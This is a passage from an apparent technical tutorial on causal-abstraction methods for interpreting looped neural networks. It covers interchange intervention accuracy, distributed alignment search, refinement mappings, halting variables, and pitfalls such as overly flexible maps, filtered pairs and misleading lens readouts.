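This last model does not record how many passes the list needed or what the list looked like after the first one. It also cannot represent an intervention on a single pass. Setting the first element to 5 after the first pass changes the list to 5, 1, 3, and the remaining passes sort it into 1, 3, 5. The last model has a variable for the first element of the finished list, but fixing that variable is a different intervention. The model also cannot distinguish bubble sort from other sorting methods, because every correct method produces the same final values. To find out which looping algorithm a network uses, an analyst has to stop merging before this point.

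A model of settled values can still predict the effects of some interventions. Rubenstein and colleagues prove that a model of a system's settled behavior can be an exact transformation of a model of its behavior over time. Consider the loop h(t) = ½ · h(t−1) + 4, which settles at 8 from any starting point. If the analyst sets the state to 20 once, it returns to 8, but it stays at 20 if the analyst holds it there in every iteration. In a model with one variable for the settled state, setting that variable to 20 corresponds to the sustained change, while the single change corresponds to no intervention. Only sustained changes can therefore test this model's predictions about changes to its variable.

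The settled values may also depend on where the system started. *Beyond Structural Causal Models* (2018) demonstrates this with an enzyme reaction. The equations for the final amounts have several solutions, and the reaction reaches one of them depending on the starting amounts, which do not appear in the equations. Similarly, in sorting, the condition that no neighboring elements are out of order holds for every sorted list, so it does not determine which sorted list a given input should produce. Geiger and colleagues' final model avoids this problem by keeping the input list as separate variables.

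### When the two models take different numbers of steps

Some experiments give the network as many iterations as the algorithm has steps. For example, the looped transformers in *What Makes Recurrence Generalize Across Lengths?* (2026) had one iteration for each swap in the training example. But even when the numbers match, the network does not necessarily perform one step in each iteration, as the eight-hop network in *Shared Weights, Selected Computations* showed.

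Suppose a network for the six-node task always makes two hops per iteration. On the source input, which starts at node 4 with four hops, the one-hop algorithm visits 5, 6, 1 and 2, while the network's states are 6 and 2. No network variables match the algorithm's first and third nodes, so their groups would be empty, which constructive abstraction does not allow. The algorithm is therefore not a constructive abstraction of this network, although both give the same answers.

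Removing the first and third nodes from the algorithm leaves a shorter algorithm that makes two hops per step, and this one passes the test. If the analyst replaces the network's 6 with a 3 after iteration 1, the network outputs 5, and so does the shorter algorithm. But the analyst can no longer ask what would happen if the node after one hop were different.

Suppose the network makes only one hop in its last iteration when the number of hops is odd. With three hops from node 4, its states are 6 and 1. The second iteration then corresponds to the algorithm's third node, but with four hops it corresponds to the fourth. This is a problem because a group cannot change with the input. If the algorithm copies its final node forward, its fourth node is also 1, and the second iteration can be grouped with the fourth node in both cases.

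Computer scientists have another way to compare systems that run at different speeds. In *The Existence of Refinement Mappings* (1988; journal version 1991), Abadi and Lamport consider whether a detailed description of a system correctly implements a simpler one. A refinement mapping translates each state of the detailed system into a state of the simpler one. Every step of the detailed system must become either a permitted step of the simpler system or a step in which nothing changes, which they call stuttering.

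Their example is a pair of clocks that display hours and minutes and track seconds internally. One clock advances by one second per step and the other by ten. Rounding the time down to a multiple of ten seconds translates the first clock into the second, with nine stuttering steps for every step that changes the rounded time. No mapping works in the opposite direction, because the one-second clock changes its display only every 60 steps, while the ten-second clock changes its display every six.

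A network that needs two iterations per hop is like the one-second clock. In the base run, its nodes might be 1, 2, 2 and 3 after iterations 1 to 4. The first and third iterations translate into stuttering steps, in which nothing changes, and the second and fourth into single hops. The network that makes two hops per iteration is like the ten-second clock, because moving from node 4 to node 6 in one iteration is neither a single hop nor a stuttering step.

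Abadi and Lamport solve this by adding an auxiliary variable, which slows the faster system down without affecting its visible behavior. For the two-hop network, the variable could split each iteration into two halves:

| Network's node | Half of the iteration | Algorithm's node |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | First | 4 |
| 4 | Second | 5 |
| 6 | First | 6 |
| 6 | Second | 1 |
| 2 | First | 2 |

The mapping now translates the network's states into the algorithm's full walk, but it gets the 5 by adding a hop to the network's 4. The network has no separate activation for the 5, so no intervention can set the algorithm's first node to 3 while leaving its starting node at 4. A refinement mapping only has to account for the sequences of states that the network produces without intervention, while a causal abstraction also has to account for those that result from interventions.

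Auxiliary variables can also change when a choice appears to be made. An algorithm might draw its run length at the start, while a network like PonderNet makes a random draw after every iteration. Abadi and Lamport's prophecy variable can connect the two by recording the choice in advance. However, when we intervene on the stopping probabilities, the runs that change length can differ between the two models, as in the earlier PonderNet example.

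Abadi and Lamport prove that if a detailed system's visible behavior fits the simpler description, then auxiliary variables can always create a refinement mapping, under three technical conditions. Lamport and Merz (2017), in *Auxiliary Variables in TLA+*, give separate rules for variables that record the past, predict the future or add stuttering. For a neural network, Abadi and Lamport's theorem means that finding such a mapping adds little evidence beyond the agreement between the network's answers and the algorithm's. Refinement mappings are more useful for planning the alignment, since they show which of the algorithm's steps have no network iteration of their own.

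### Interchange intervention accuracy

Trained networks seldom satisfy the equation for exact transformation on every intervention, so analysts usually report how often the two models agree. For a variable X and a set D of base and source inputs, interchange intervention accuracy is

IIA = (1/|D|) · Σ 1[L(b)[X ← X(s)] = H(b)[X ← X(s)]]

The sum runs over the pairs (b, s) in D. The term 1[…] is 1 if the network and the algorithm give the same output after the intervention and 0 otherwise. In the network, X stands for the group of activations assigned to the variable. If the base and source are always the same input, the formula gives the ordinary rate of agreement between the network's and the algorithm's answers.

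In the six-node machine, take every combination of a base start node b and a source start node s, with two hops in the base run and four in the source run. This gives 36 pairs. The analyst replaces the node after iteration 1 of the base run, which then makes one more hop. Counting around the cycle, the results are:

| Matching rule | Inserted node | Output |
|---|---|---|
| From the start | s + 1 | s + 2 |
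| By fraction completed | s + 2 | s + 3 |
| From the end | s + 3 | s + 4 |

If the analyst uses the same rule in the network and the algorithm, the outputs agree for all 36 pairs and the accuracy is 1. If the analyst instead counts from the start in the network and from the end in the algorithm, the outputs are always two nodes apart and the accuracy is 0, even though the network and the algorithm are still the same machine.

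A network that ignores the inserted node would still output b + 2, which matches the prediction s + 2 whenever the two runs start at the same node. This happens in 6 of the 36 pairs, so the network's accuracy would be about 0.17. An accuracy well below this, such as 0, suggests a systematic error like mismatched iterations rather than a missing variable.

Averaging over run lengths can hide the error. Suppose half of the source runs have two hops. All three rules select iteration 1 for those runs, so the two models agree on them. The overall accuracy is then 0.5, which looks like partial success, but the models always agree when the base and source lengths are equal and never agree when they differ. The analyst should report accuracy separately for each combination of base and source lengths.

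The usual score also compares only the outputs. If an intervention made the network go around the cycle one more time than the algorithm predicts, the network would still end at the right node, six iterations late, and the intervention would count as a success. Including the run length in the output prevents this.

### Finding where the network stores a variable

In the six-node machine, the node v and the number of hops left r are separate numbers, but a trained network may spread each over many neurons. Suppose one neuron stores v − r and another stores v + r. After iteration 1, the base run has v = 2 and r = 1, so its neurons hold 1 and 3. The source run has v = 5 and r = 3, so its neurons hold 2 and 8. Copying only the second neuron from the source run into the base run gives 1 and 8, which corresponds to node 4.5 with 3.5 hops left.

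The analyst can instead recover v and r from the neurons, swap only v, and convert back. This gives v = 5 and r = 1, so the neurons have values 4 and 6, and the machine correctly moves on to node 6. This change of coordinates is a 45-degree rotation, apart from a scale factor.

Distributed alignment search learns a rotation of this kind for a trained network. The analyst chooses a number of dimensions d for the variable and exchanges the first d coordinates after the rotation:

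h(new) = Q⁻¹((I − D) · Q · h(base) + D · Q · h(source))

Q is the rotation, I is the identity matrix, and D is a diagonal matrix with ones in the first d places and zeros elsewhere. Training adjusts only Q, not the network's weights, so that the network's output after the exchange matches the algorithm's prediction. The analyst then measures interchange intervention accuracy on new pairs of inputs. Because the training targets come from the algorithm, they already depend on the matching rule and on whether halting is free.

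For a looped network, the analyst can learn one subspace for all iterations or a different one for each. Sharing a subspace is the stronger hypothesis, because it assumes the network keeps the variable in the same place throughout the run. The analyst can fit a shared subspace to data from every iteration, including the late ones that few inputs reach. Separate subspaces allow the location to change, but there is less data to fit each one. In a 128-dimensional state, a 16-dimensional subspace has 16 × 112 = 1,792 free parameters, so eight separate subspaces have 14,336.

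Separate subspaces also complicate exchanges between different iterations. Let R(t) be the matrix whose d rows are the directions for iteration t. To move a value from source iteration u to base iteration t, the analyst reads it with one matrix and writes it with the other:

h(new) = h(base) + R(t)ᵀ · (R(u) · h(source) − R(t) · h(base))

This works only if the coordinates mean the same thing in both matrices. Training each matrix on exchanges within its own iteration does not ensure that, because rotating the coordinates inside the subspace leaves those exchanges unchanged. The first coordinate at iteration 1 might correspond to the second at iteration 3. The analyst therefore has to train the matrices together, on exchanges between iterations.

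Blayney and colleagues found that many looped models repeat the same stages of processing in every iteration, which favors a shared subspace. But the steering experiments in *Shared Weights, Selected Computations* made the same weights perform different operations by changing the incoming state, so the variable's role may change between iterations, which would favor separate subspaces. A practical approach is to start with a shared subspace and keep it unless separate ones do clearly better on new inputs.

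### A number variable that determines when to stop

*Emergent Symbol-like Number Variables in Artificial Neural Networks* (Grant, Goodman and McClelland, 2025) tested a shared subspace in networks with runs of varying length. The networks read between 1 and 20 item tokens, followed by a trigger token. They then had to produce as many response tokens as there were item tokens, followed by an end token. The networks were GRUs and LSTMs, two types of recurrent network that update a hidden state after each token. Unlike most looped transformers, they receive a new token at every step, but they also have to determine when to stop.

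Grant and colleagues compared two algorithms. The up-down algorithm stores the current phase and a single count that rises with each item and falls with each response. It stops when the count returns to 0. The up-up algorithm counts items and responses separately and stops when the two counts are equal.

For each variable, they learned one rotation for all steps. They chose the source step and the receiving step independently, exchanged the variable and let the network continue until it produced its own end token. In one example, the receiving network has read one item and given one response, so it is about to stop. The source network has read three items. After the exchange, the receiving network should give three more responses before it stops. A trial counted as correct only if every remaining response and the end token were right, so the score also depended on whether the network stopped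 at the right step.

In one version of the task, the items and responses used different tokens. In another, they used the same token.

| Network and task | Count (up-down) | Phase (up-down) | Item count (up-up) | Response count (up-up) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRU, different tokens | 0.946 | 0.937 | 0.481 | 0.417 |
| LSTM, different tokens | 0.993 | 0.991 | 0.542 | 0.537 |
| GRU, same token | 0.370 | 0.373 | 0.250 | 0.402 |
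| LSTM, same token | 0.958 | 0.950 | 0.860 | 0.801 |

When the tokens differed, both types of network fitted the up-down algorithm much better than the up-up one. The exchanges combined steps from different points in runs of different lengths, so this is strong evidence that a trained network can keep a halting variable in the same form from step to step. Looking at individual neurons would not have been enough, because in a small LSTM, exchanging two neurons that closely followed the count gave an accuracy of only 0.399.

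The accuracy fell gradually for larger numbers and for larger differences between the two counts. The networks had more practice with small numbers, because every long sequence also passes through the small counts, but Grant and colleagues did not test whether this caused the decline. In a looped network, a similar decline could make exchanges between distant iterations look less successful even if the matching rule is right.

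In the GRUs that used the same token for items and responses, by contrast, the states moved along a line during the responses at a speed that depended on the total number of items. Grant and colleagues tried an algorithm that likewise tracks progress as a share of a fixed distance, which resembles matching iterations by fraction completed. Its accuracy with a rotation was only 58.1%.

They then replaced the rotation with a more flexible map from a large family of invertible linear transformations. The accuracy for the count in these GRUs rose from 0.370 to 0.991, but the accuracies for the two variables of the up-up algorithm also rose, to 0.974 and 0.981. The flexible map can combine variables, and the single count is the item count minus the response count. High accuracy with such a map therefore shows that the analyst can control the network through the variable, but not which of the two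 algorithms the network uses. The algorithm based on progress fit less well, with accuracies of 0.722 in the GRUs with different tokens and 0.894 in those with the same token.

Grant and colleagues also trained two-layer transformers, which solved the task by recomputing the count from the earlier tokens at every step instead of keeping a running count. When the researchers replaced the entire state after the first layer at the latest token, the transformers continued as if nothing had changed in 96.4% of cases. Grant and colleagues prove that a transformer can update a running total of this kind only once per attention layer. Each iteration of a looped transformer adds more attention layers, so it could carry such a total for more steps, but the researchers did not test looped transformers in this experiment.

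### Different algorithms for different inputs

An accuracy of 70% could mean that the network follows the algorithm on 70% of inputs and does something else on the rest, or that the algorithm is a poor description that often happens to predict the right output. *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger, 2025) addresses this ambiguity by assigning different algorithms to different inputs. Its combined model contains the variables of all the algorithms. For each input, only one algorithm's variables are active, and the remaining variables have a null value, much like ⊥ for unused iterations.

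The method was tested on GPT-2 small, an ordinary twelve-layer transformer, after it was trained to add three numbers from 1 to 10. In the early layers, distributed alignment search found the three numbers separately, and by layer 11 it found only their sum. In the layers between, several algorithms partly fitted the network. Among those that compute a partial sum, the one that adds the first two numbers first fitted best, but it did not fit every input.

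An algorithm whose only intermediate variable is the final answer always gets perfect interchange intervention accuracy, but it doesn't explain how the network computes that answer. Pîslar and colleagues therefore measure both a hypothesis's faithfulness, which is its interchange intervention accuracy, and its strength, which is the share of inputs it assigns to an algorithm with some real internal structure.

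To divide the inputs, they first test each algorithm on every pair. For each algorithm, they then rank the inputs by how many of the exchanges involving them succeed, and add inputs to the algorithm's group in that order as long as the group's average accuracy stays above a threshold. They assign the largest group to its algorithm and continue the search with the remaining inputs.

At thresholds of 0.9 and above, combinations covered more inputs than single algorithms. The difference was clearest when GPT-2 small evaluated logical expressions, a task with 64 possible inputs. When perfect accuracy was required, the single algorithms in one comparison covered at most 50% of the inputs, while a combination covered 75%. In another comparison, each single algorithm covered less than half of the inputs, while a combination covered 88%. At a threshold of 0.8, single algorithms already covered every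 input. The search selects inputs using the same exchanges that determine the score, so these figures describe the inputs it examined and may be too high for new ones.

This method suits looped networks that make one hop per iteration on some inputs and two on others. An analyst could assign a one-hop algorithm to the first group and a two-hop algorithm to the second. Dividing the inputs by run length would defeat the purpose of the test, because a group's accuracy depends only on exchanges between its own members, so the analyst would never exchange values between runs of different lengths.

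Interventions that change the run length cause a further problem, because the combined model selects its algorithm from the original input alone. Suppose it has one algorithm for inputs with up to two hops and another for longer ones. If the analyst changes the number of hops left from 1 to 3 after the first hop of the base run, the run takes four hops in total, but the combined model still uses the algorithm for short runs. For a looped network, the selection should depend on the current hop count or halting score, so that an intervention can change which algorithm applies.

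## Checking that a result is not produced by the method

An interchange test can give a high score to a network that does not follow the proposed algorithm, and a low score to one that does. Most causes of these errors also affect fixed-depth networks, but a variable number of iterations makes several of them easier to miss.

### Maps that are too flexible

Distributed alignment search allows only rotations when it looks for a variable in the network's activations. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that without such a restriction, some invertible map aligns any algorithm for a task with any network that meets five assumptions:

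- There are countably many possible inputs, as with text.
- No two inputs lead to the same state in any layer.
- In every layer, each possible output has some state that produces it.
- The network's neurons can form groups that come in the same order as the algorithm's variables.
- The network solves the task.

The second and third assumptions explain why so much is possible. If every state identifies its input, a map can in effect look up what the algorithm would compute on that input. It can then supply a state that produces the predicted output, provided every output has such a state.

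The experiments suggest that researchers can find such maps in practice. Sutter and colleagues first used a small three-layer network that compares two pairs of objects. When the map was limited to rotations, accuracy dropped in the third layer, which seemed to show where the network stops keeping the comparisons separate. With a flexible map, accuracy was nearly perfect in every layer, and above 80% even in an untrained network.

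Another test used language models with 31 to 410 million parameters, on sentences where the model has to name the person who receives something. The flexible map reached perfect accuracy on untrained models of every size, although an untrained model cannot do the task. Rotations came close to perfect accuracy only in the fully trained 410-million-parameter model. But the flexible map's accuracy was low when the test sentences contained names that did not appear in the sentences used to fit it.

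*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) treats the theorem as a stronger form of an old philosophical argument that almost any physical system carries out almost any computation if the translation between them is loose enough. Philosophers had hoped to block this argument by requiring the right causal relations, but the theorem suggests that the translation needs limits as well.

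In a looped network, a separate map for each iteration adds further freedom. Suppose every input to the six-node task has four hops, and a network keeps its start node unchanged for four iterations, then finds the answer in a table. This network never makes a hop. But if the analyst's map adds 1 to the state after iteration 1, 2 after iteration 2 and so on, it gives exactly the nodes that a hopping algorithm visits:

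| After iteration | Network's state | Node according to the map |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 5 |
| 2 | 4 | 6 |
| 3 | 4 | 1 |
| 4 | 4 | 2 |

Exchanges at the same iteration don't expose the problem. If the base run starts at node 1 and the analyst replaces the state after iteration 1 with the state above, the network outputs 2. The algorithm also predicts 2, which is three hops on from node 5. The hopping algorithm is even a constructive abstraction of this network by the definition in the previous section, because each iteration's state is a separate group with its own function π.

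The definition cannot exclude this case because adding t to the state after iteration t is an invertible change of coordinates inside each group. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (Zaghw, Brendel and Reizinger, 2026) proves that any such change preserves every constructive abstraction built on those groups. Changes that mix groups can break an abstraction. For example, suppose a network stores two bits, and the new coordinates replace the first bit with a 1 if the two bits differ and a 0 if they match. Setting the original first bit to 0 then means copying the second bit into the first position, so the intervention no longer sets a variable to a fixed value.

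The analyst therefore has to require that the same map work at every iteration, which the definition does not. Exchanging states between different iterations can test this. If the analyst copies the source state after iteration 3 into the base run after iteration 1, the algorithm continues from node 1 with three hops left and outputs 4, but the network still outputs 2. With a separate map for each iteration, the network would have passed this test too, because the maps would have converted the inserted 4 into a 6.

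It also helps to fit the map at some iterations, such as 1 and 3, and test it at another, such as 2. This catches a map that has memorized each iteration separately, but not one that adds the iteration number t at every iteration, so the map should not receive t as an input. This requirement can be too strict, because a shared map would fail on the earlier machine that stores v + t, even though that machine does make hops. If the shared map fails, the analyst should look for separate evidence of how the network uses the iteration number.

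*Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems* (2026) recommends three other safeguards: groups that do not overlap, tests that penalize maps for ignoring causal influences, and interventions on several variables at once. According to the paper, these reduce the problem but do not remove it. The network that never hops has groups that do not overlap, and it gives the predicted output even when the analyst changes two iterations together. The simplest additional control is to fit the same kind of map to an untrained copy of the network. If the score is still high, it probably comes from the map rather than the network.

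### Discarding the pairs that test the halting rule

Discarding pairs in which the patch changes the run length removes the cases that test the halting rule.

In the six-node machine with halting free, six start nodes and one to four hops give 24 inputs and 576 ordered pairs, including each input paired with itself. The analyst copies the whole source state after iteration 1 into the base run at the same point. The altered run then lasts as long as the source run, so its length changes whenever the two hop counts differ. Discarding the pairs where the length changes leaves 144, all with equal hop counts.

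Now suppose the proposed algorithm is wrong about halting. It sets the run length from the hop count at the start and ignores any later change to the count. For the usual base and source runs, it predicts the fixed-length output, 6, but the machine outputs 2. On the 144 remaining pairs, the algorithm and the machine always agree, so the accuracy is 1. On the 432 discarded pairs, they never agree, so the accuracy on all pairs is 0.25.

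Filtering is an even bigger problem when the analyst copies only the hop count, because in every remaining pair the copied count equals the one it replaces, so the intervention changes nothing. If the analyst instead copies whole states and matches iterations from the end, the run length never changes and the filter removes nothing. The same exclusion rule can therefore affect two studies of one network very differently.

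Counting the pairs for each combination of base and source length reveals the problem, because the combinations where the two lengths differ will have almost no pairs. The analyst can also calculate the accuracy twice, counting all excluded pairs first as failures and then as successes. Here the two values are 0.25 and 1, which are too far apart to support any claim about halting.

Choosing inputs before the intervention is safer than choosing them afterward. For example, an analyst might keep only questions that the network answers correctly. The conclusion then applies only to those questions, but the analyst has not selected them by the effect under study.

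### States that the network never produces

A patch can create a state, or a combination of state and iteration number, that no ordinary run contains. If inputs to the six-node machine have at most four hops, a run can have at most two hops left after iteration 2. Copying the source's state after iteration 1, (5, 3), into the base run after iteration 2 leaves three hops, which no ordinary run has at that point. The machine can still process this state because it does not use the iteration number, and it stops after five iterations. A trained network might use the iteration number, or become unstable when run for more iterations than it was trained on.

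The size of a state can also reveal which iteration it came from. In *Dense Supervision Is Not Enough*, Sharma and Vu (2026) trained small looped language models with four iterations and a loss on the prediction after each one. When the models normalized each state before making a prediction, the loss did not depend on the state's size, and the final states grew to an average length of 39,207 in the smaller model and 56,051 in the larger. Without that normalization, the averages were 44 and 77.

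Two states of different sizes can give the same prediction but respond very differently to the next iteration. The block adds an update to the state, and the same update turns a large state less than a small one. An update of size 1 at a right angle turns a state of size 1 by 45 degrees, but a state of size 10 by only about 6 degrees. A state from a late iteration may be larger than the early state it replaces, in which case updates will turn it less and the patch will look unusually persistent.

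A useful control is to rescale the inserted state to the size of the one it replaces. Sharma and Vu found that rescaling states to the size they had after iteration 1 raised the average loss by at most 0.0055, so rescaling does little harm to ordinary predictions in their models. They did not test rescaling on patches between iterations.

An unnatural state can give a network an ability that it otherwise lacks. In *DiscoLoop*, Fu, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained a looped transformer with two iterations on questions such as where a person's spouse works. After the first iteration, the output layer assigned the correct spouse a probability of almost exactly 1. But the network answered only 71.1% of new questions correctly, and 8.3% when it had seen the facts in training but never in a two-step question.

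The state identified the spouse, but it had a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 with the vector that the network uses when the spouse's name appears in the input. When Fu and colleagues mixed the state in roughly equal parts with that vector, accuracy approached 100% on both kinds of question. This shows that the block can look up the second fact when it receives a suitable state, but an analyst who tested only the patched network would greatly overestimate how often the unaltered network does so.

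Where possible, the analyst should compare the patched run with an ordinary run that reaches the same values. In the six-node machine, inserting the node 5 into the base run gives (5, 1) after iteration 1. An ordinary run on the input (4, 2) also reaches (5, 1), and both runs output 6. In a trained network, the later states of the two runs should also be similar. If only the outputs agree, the patch may be affecting the output through a mechanism that ordinary runs do not use.

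### Readouts that miss content or invent it

*Latent Chain-of-Thought?* tested whether Huginn solves arithmetic problems step by step inside its loop. The paper used problems of the form (9 + 8) × 2 and prompted the model to give only the answer. If the model worked in steps, the intermediate result should become readable before the final one.

Lu and colleagues read Huginn's states in two ways. The logit lens applies the model's output layer directly to a state, while the coda lens first passes the state through the two layers that normally run after the loop. The two lenses often gave different results for the same state. After the fourth layer of the repeated block, the logit lens gave unrelated words such as "friendships", while the coda lens gave digits. After the first layer, the logit lens gave mostly digits, and the coda lens gave words such as "answer" and "clarification".

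Huginn answered 19% of the 2,000 problems correctly. For the main test, Lu and colleagues kept 67 correctly answered problems whose intermediate and final results were different single digits. For each lens, they used the layer that worked best. The intermediate and final results both became prominent within the first few iterations, and the intermediate result did not come first. In most examples the two changed places at around iteration 6, and the researchers did not explain why. More iterations helped little on the school mathematics problems of GSM8K, where accuracy rose from 3.11% at 4 iterations to 4.93% at 32. When the model could write out its reasoning, it scored at least 24.87%.

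Later work suggests that steps can seem to be missing either because the readout is poor or because the model did not take them. Wang and Reid found that the logit lens recovered Huginn's actual next token at only 15 to 25% of positions inside the loop. With the Jacobian lens, they could read the intermediate concept "French" by iteration 3 in a question about the currency of the country with the Eiffel Tower. In a harder riddle about the boot-shaped country, "Italy" hardly appeared even with this lens, and Huginn gave the wrong answer.

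The other explanation is training. Lam-Muir (2026), in *The Ignition Is Real, and It Lives at the Readout*, trained a small looped model to follow chains of up to ten facts. The model answered nearly all the questions correctly, but the intermediate entities were not readable through the output layer at any iteration. In the model of Fu and colleagues, the intermediate entity was almost perfectly readable. Lam-Muir attributes the difference to the training regime, which is plausible, but the models also differ in design and chain length.

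Results from related models are also evidence against a general rule. *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?* (2026) examined models that reason with hidden vectors instead of written steps. When the models needed those vectors, the researchers could decode the expected steps for up to 65–93% of correct answers, depending on the setting. But on logic problems, the models could almost always give the same answers without the vectors.

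The results for Huginn are therefore weak evidence that it lacks intermediate steps, and Lu and colleagues say their tools may have missed them. They suggest trying activation patching next. For example, the analyst could take the intermediate value 8 from a run on 2 × 4 + 5 and insert it into a run on 2 × 3 + 1. If the model uses that value, the answer should change from 7 to 9, whether or not a lens can decode the 8.

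Readouts can also show a trend that is not in the network. When Wang and Reid used lenses aimed at only four of Huginn's sixteen iterations, concepts seemed to accumulate over the run. With a lens for every iteration, the number of concept occurrences was almost level through the middle of the run, at 31 to 44 per iteration on one prompt. The apparent increase came from the uneven distances between the states and the lenses' targets.

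The choice of measure can also create a false trend, and Lam-Muir withdrew an earlier finding for this reason. After the correct answer appeared, the state's steps were twice as large as before when measured by distance, but only 6% as large when measured by change of direction. About 96% of the later movement, in squared length, only stretched or shrank the state, which does not affect the output layer's result.

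Before relying on a readout, the analyst should test it on states whose content is known and compare iterations at the same distance from the lens's target. The Jacobian lens can also miss information that the network holds but is not currently using, because it measures how a state influences later states.

### Averages that hide groups of inputs

Li, Tan and colleagues (2026, *Bucketing the Good Apples*) sort inputs by how well an algorithm describes the network on them, as Pîslar and colleagues do. They start with a candidate alignment and a set of inputs that the network answers correctly. They draw a graph with one point for each input, and join two inputs if exchanges in both directions match the algorithm. The algorithm describes a group well if at least 98% of its pairs are joined. Finally, they train a classifier to predict which group a new input belongs to.

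In one test, GPT-2 small had learned to evaluate "(A and B) or C". A proposed variable for the final answer had an accuracy of about 0.78 at an early position. The method separated inputs where "A and B" was false from those where it was true. When "A and B" is false, the answer is C, so activations that hold only C can appear to hold the final answer. The split showed that the algorithm needed a separate variable for "A and B", and repeating the method on that variable separated A from B.

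In another test, a language model had to retrieve an item from one of ten groups in a prompt. The hypothesis that the model finds the item by position worked for the first three groups and the last, but not for those in between. A classifier using the model's internal features could pick out new inputs on which the hypothesis was 98% accurate.

High accuracy within a group is weak evidence if the exchanges in that group are not supposed to change the output. Li and colleagues also looked for a variable that represents the language spoken in a city. Overall accuracy was 14.3%, but it was about 98% among English-speaking cities and among Spanish-speaking ones, where exchanging the language of two cities should change nothing. The analyst should count how many exchanges in each group are supposed to change the output.

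The same problem arises with run length. For the earlier algorithm that fixes the run length at the start, we can join two of the 24 inputs if whole-state exchanges between them succeed in both directions. This joins 60 of the 276 possible pairs. The inputs form four separate groups, one for each hop count, and every exchange within a group succeeds. The failures between groups show that the algorithm leaves out the hop count's effect on halting. Reporting only the four groups' perfect scores would hide these failures, which is the same mistake as discarding pairs whose run length changes.

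Testing every pair of inputs can take a lot of compute, since 1,000 inputs require almost a million altered runs for each variable. A table of accuracy by base and source length takes less compute and is often enough to suggest what to check next.

| Pattern in the table | What to check first |
|---|---|
| High for equal lengths, near zero for different ones | The matching rule and the halting convention |
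| Falls gradually as the lengths grow apart | Whether the variable's form changes between iterations |
| Low only when the altered run is very long | Whether the run exceeds the trained depth |
| High only where the predicted output does not change | Whether the intervention has any effect |

These patterns can have other causes, so the analyst should treat them as leads. The analyst should also test the groups on new inputs, because a search through enough exchanges can find a consistent group by chance.

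### What a report should state

A report on this kind of analysis should include:

- the variables, the values they take in unused iterations, and whether one map or several connect them to the network
- whether halting was free or fixed, for which tokens, and what happened to runs that reached the time limit
- the rule for matching iterations, and whether the analyst chose it before seeing the test results
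- the number of excluded pairs for each combination of run lengths, with the reason for excluding them
- the results of the controls, including patching a run with its own values, fitting the map to an untrained network, and testing it on new inputs and iterations
- the accuracy and number of pairs for each combination of base and source length, with the share of exchanges that should change the output or the run length
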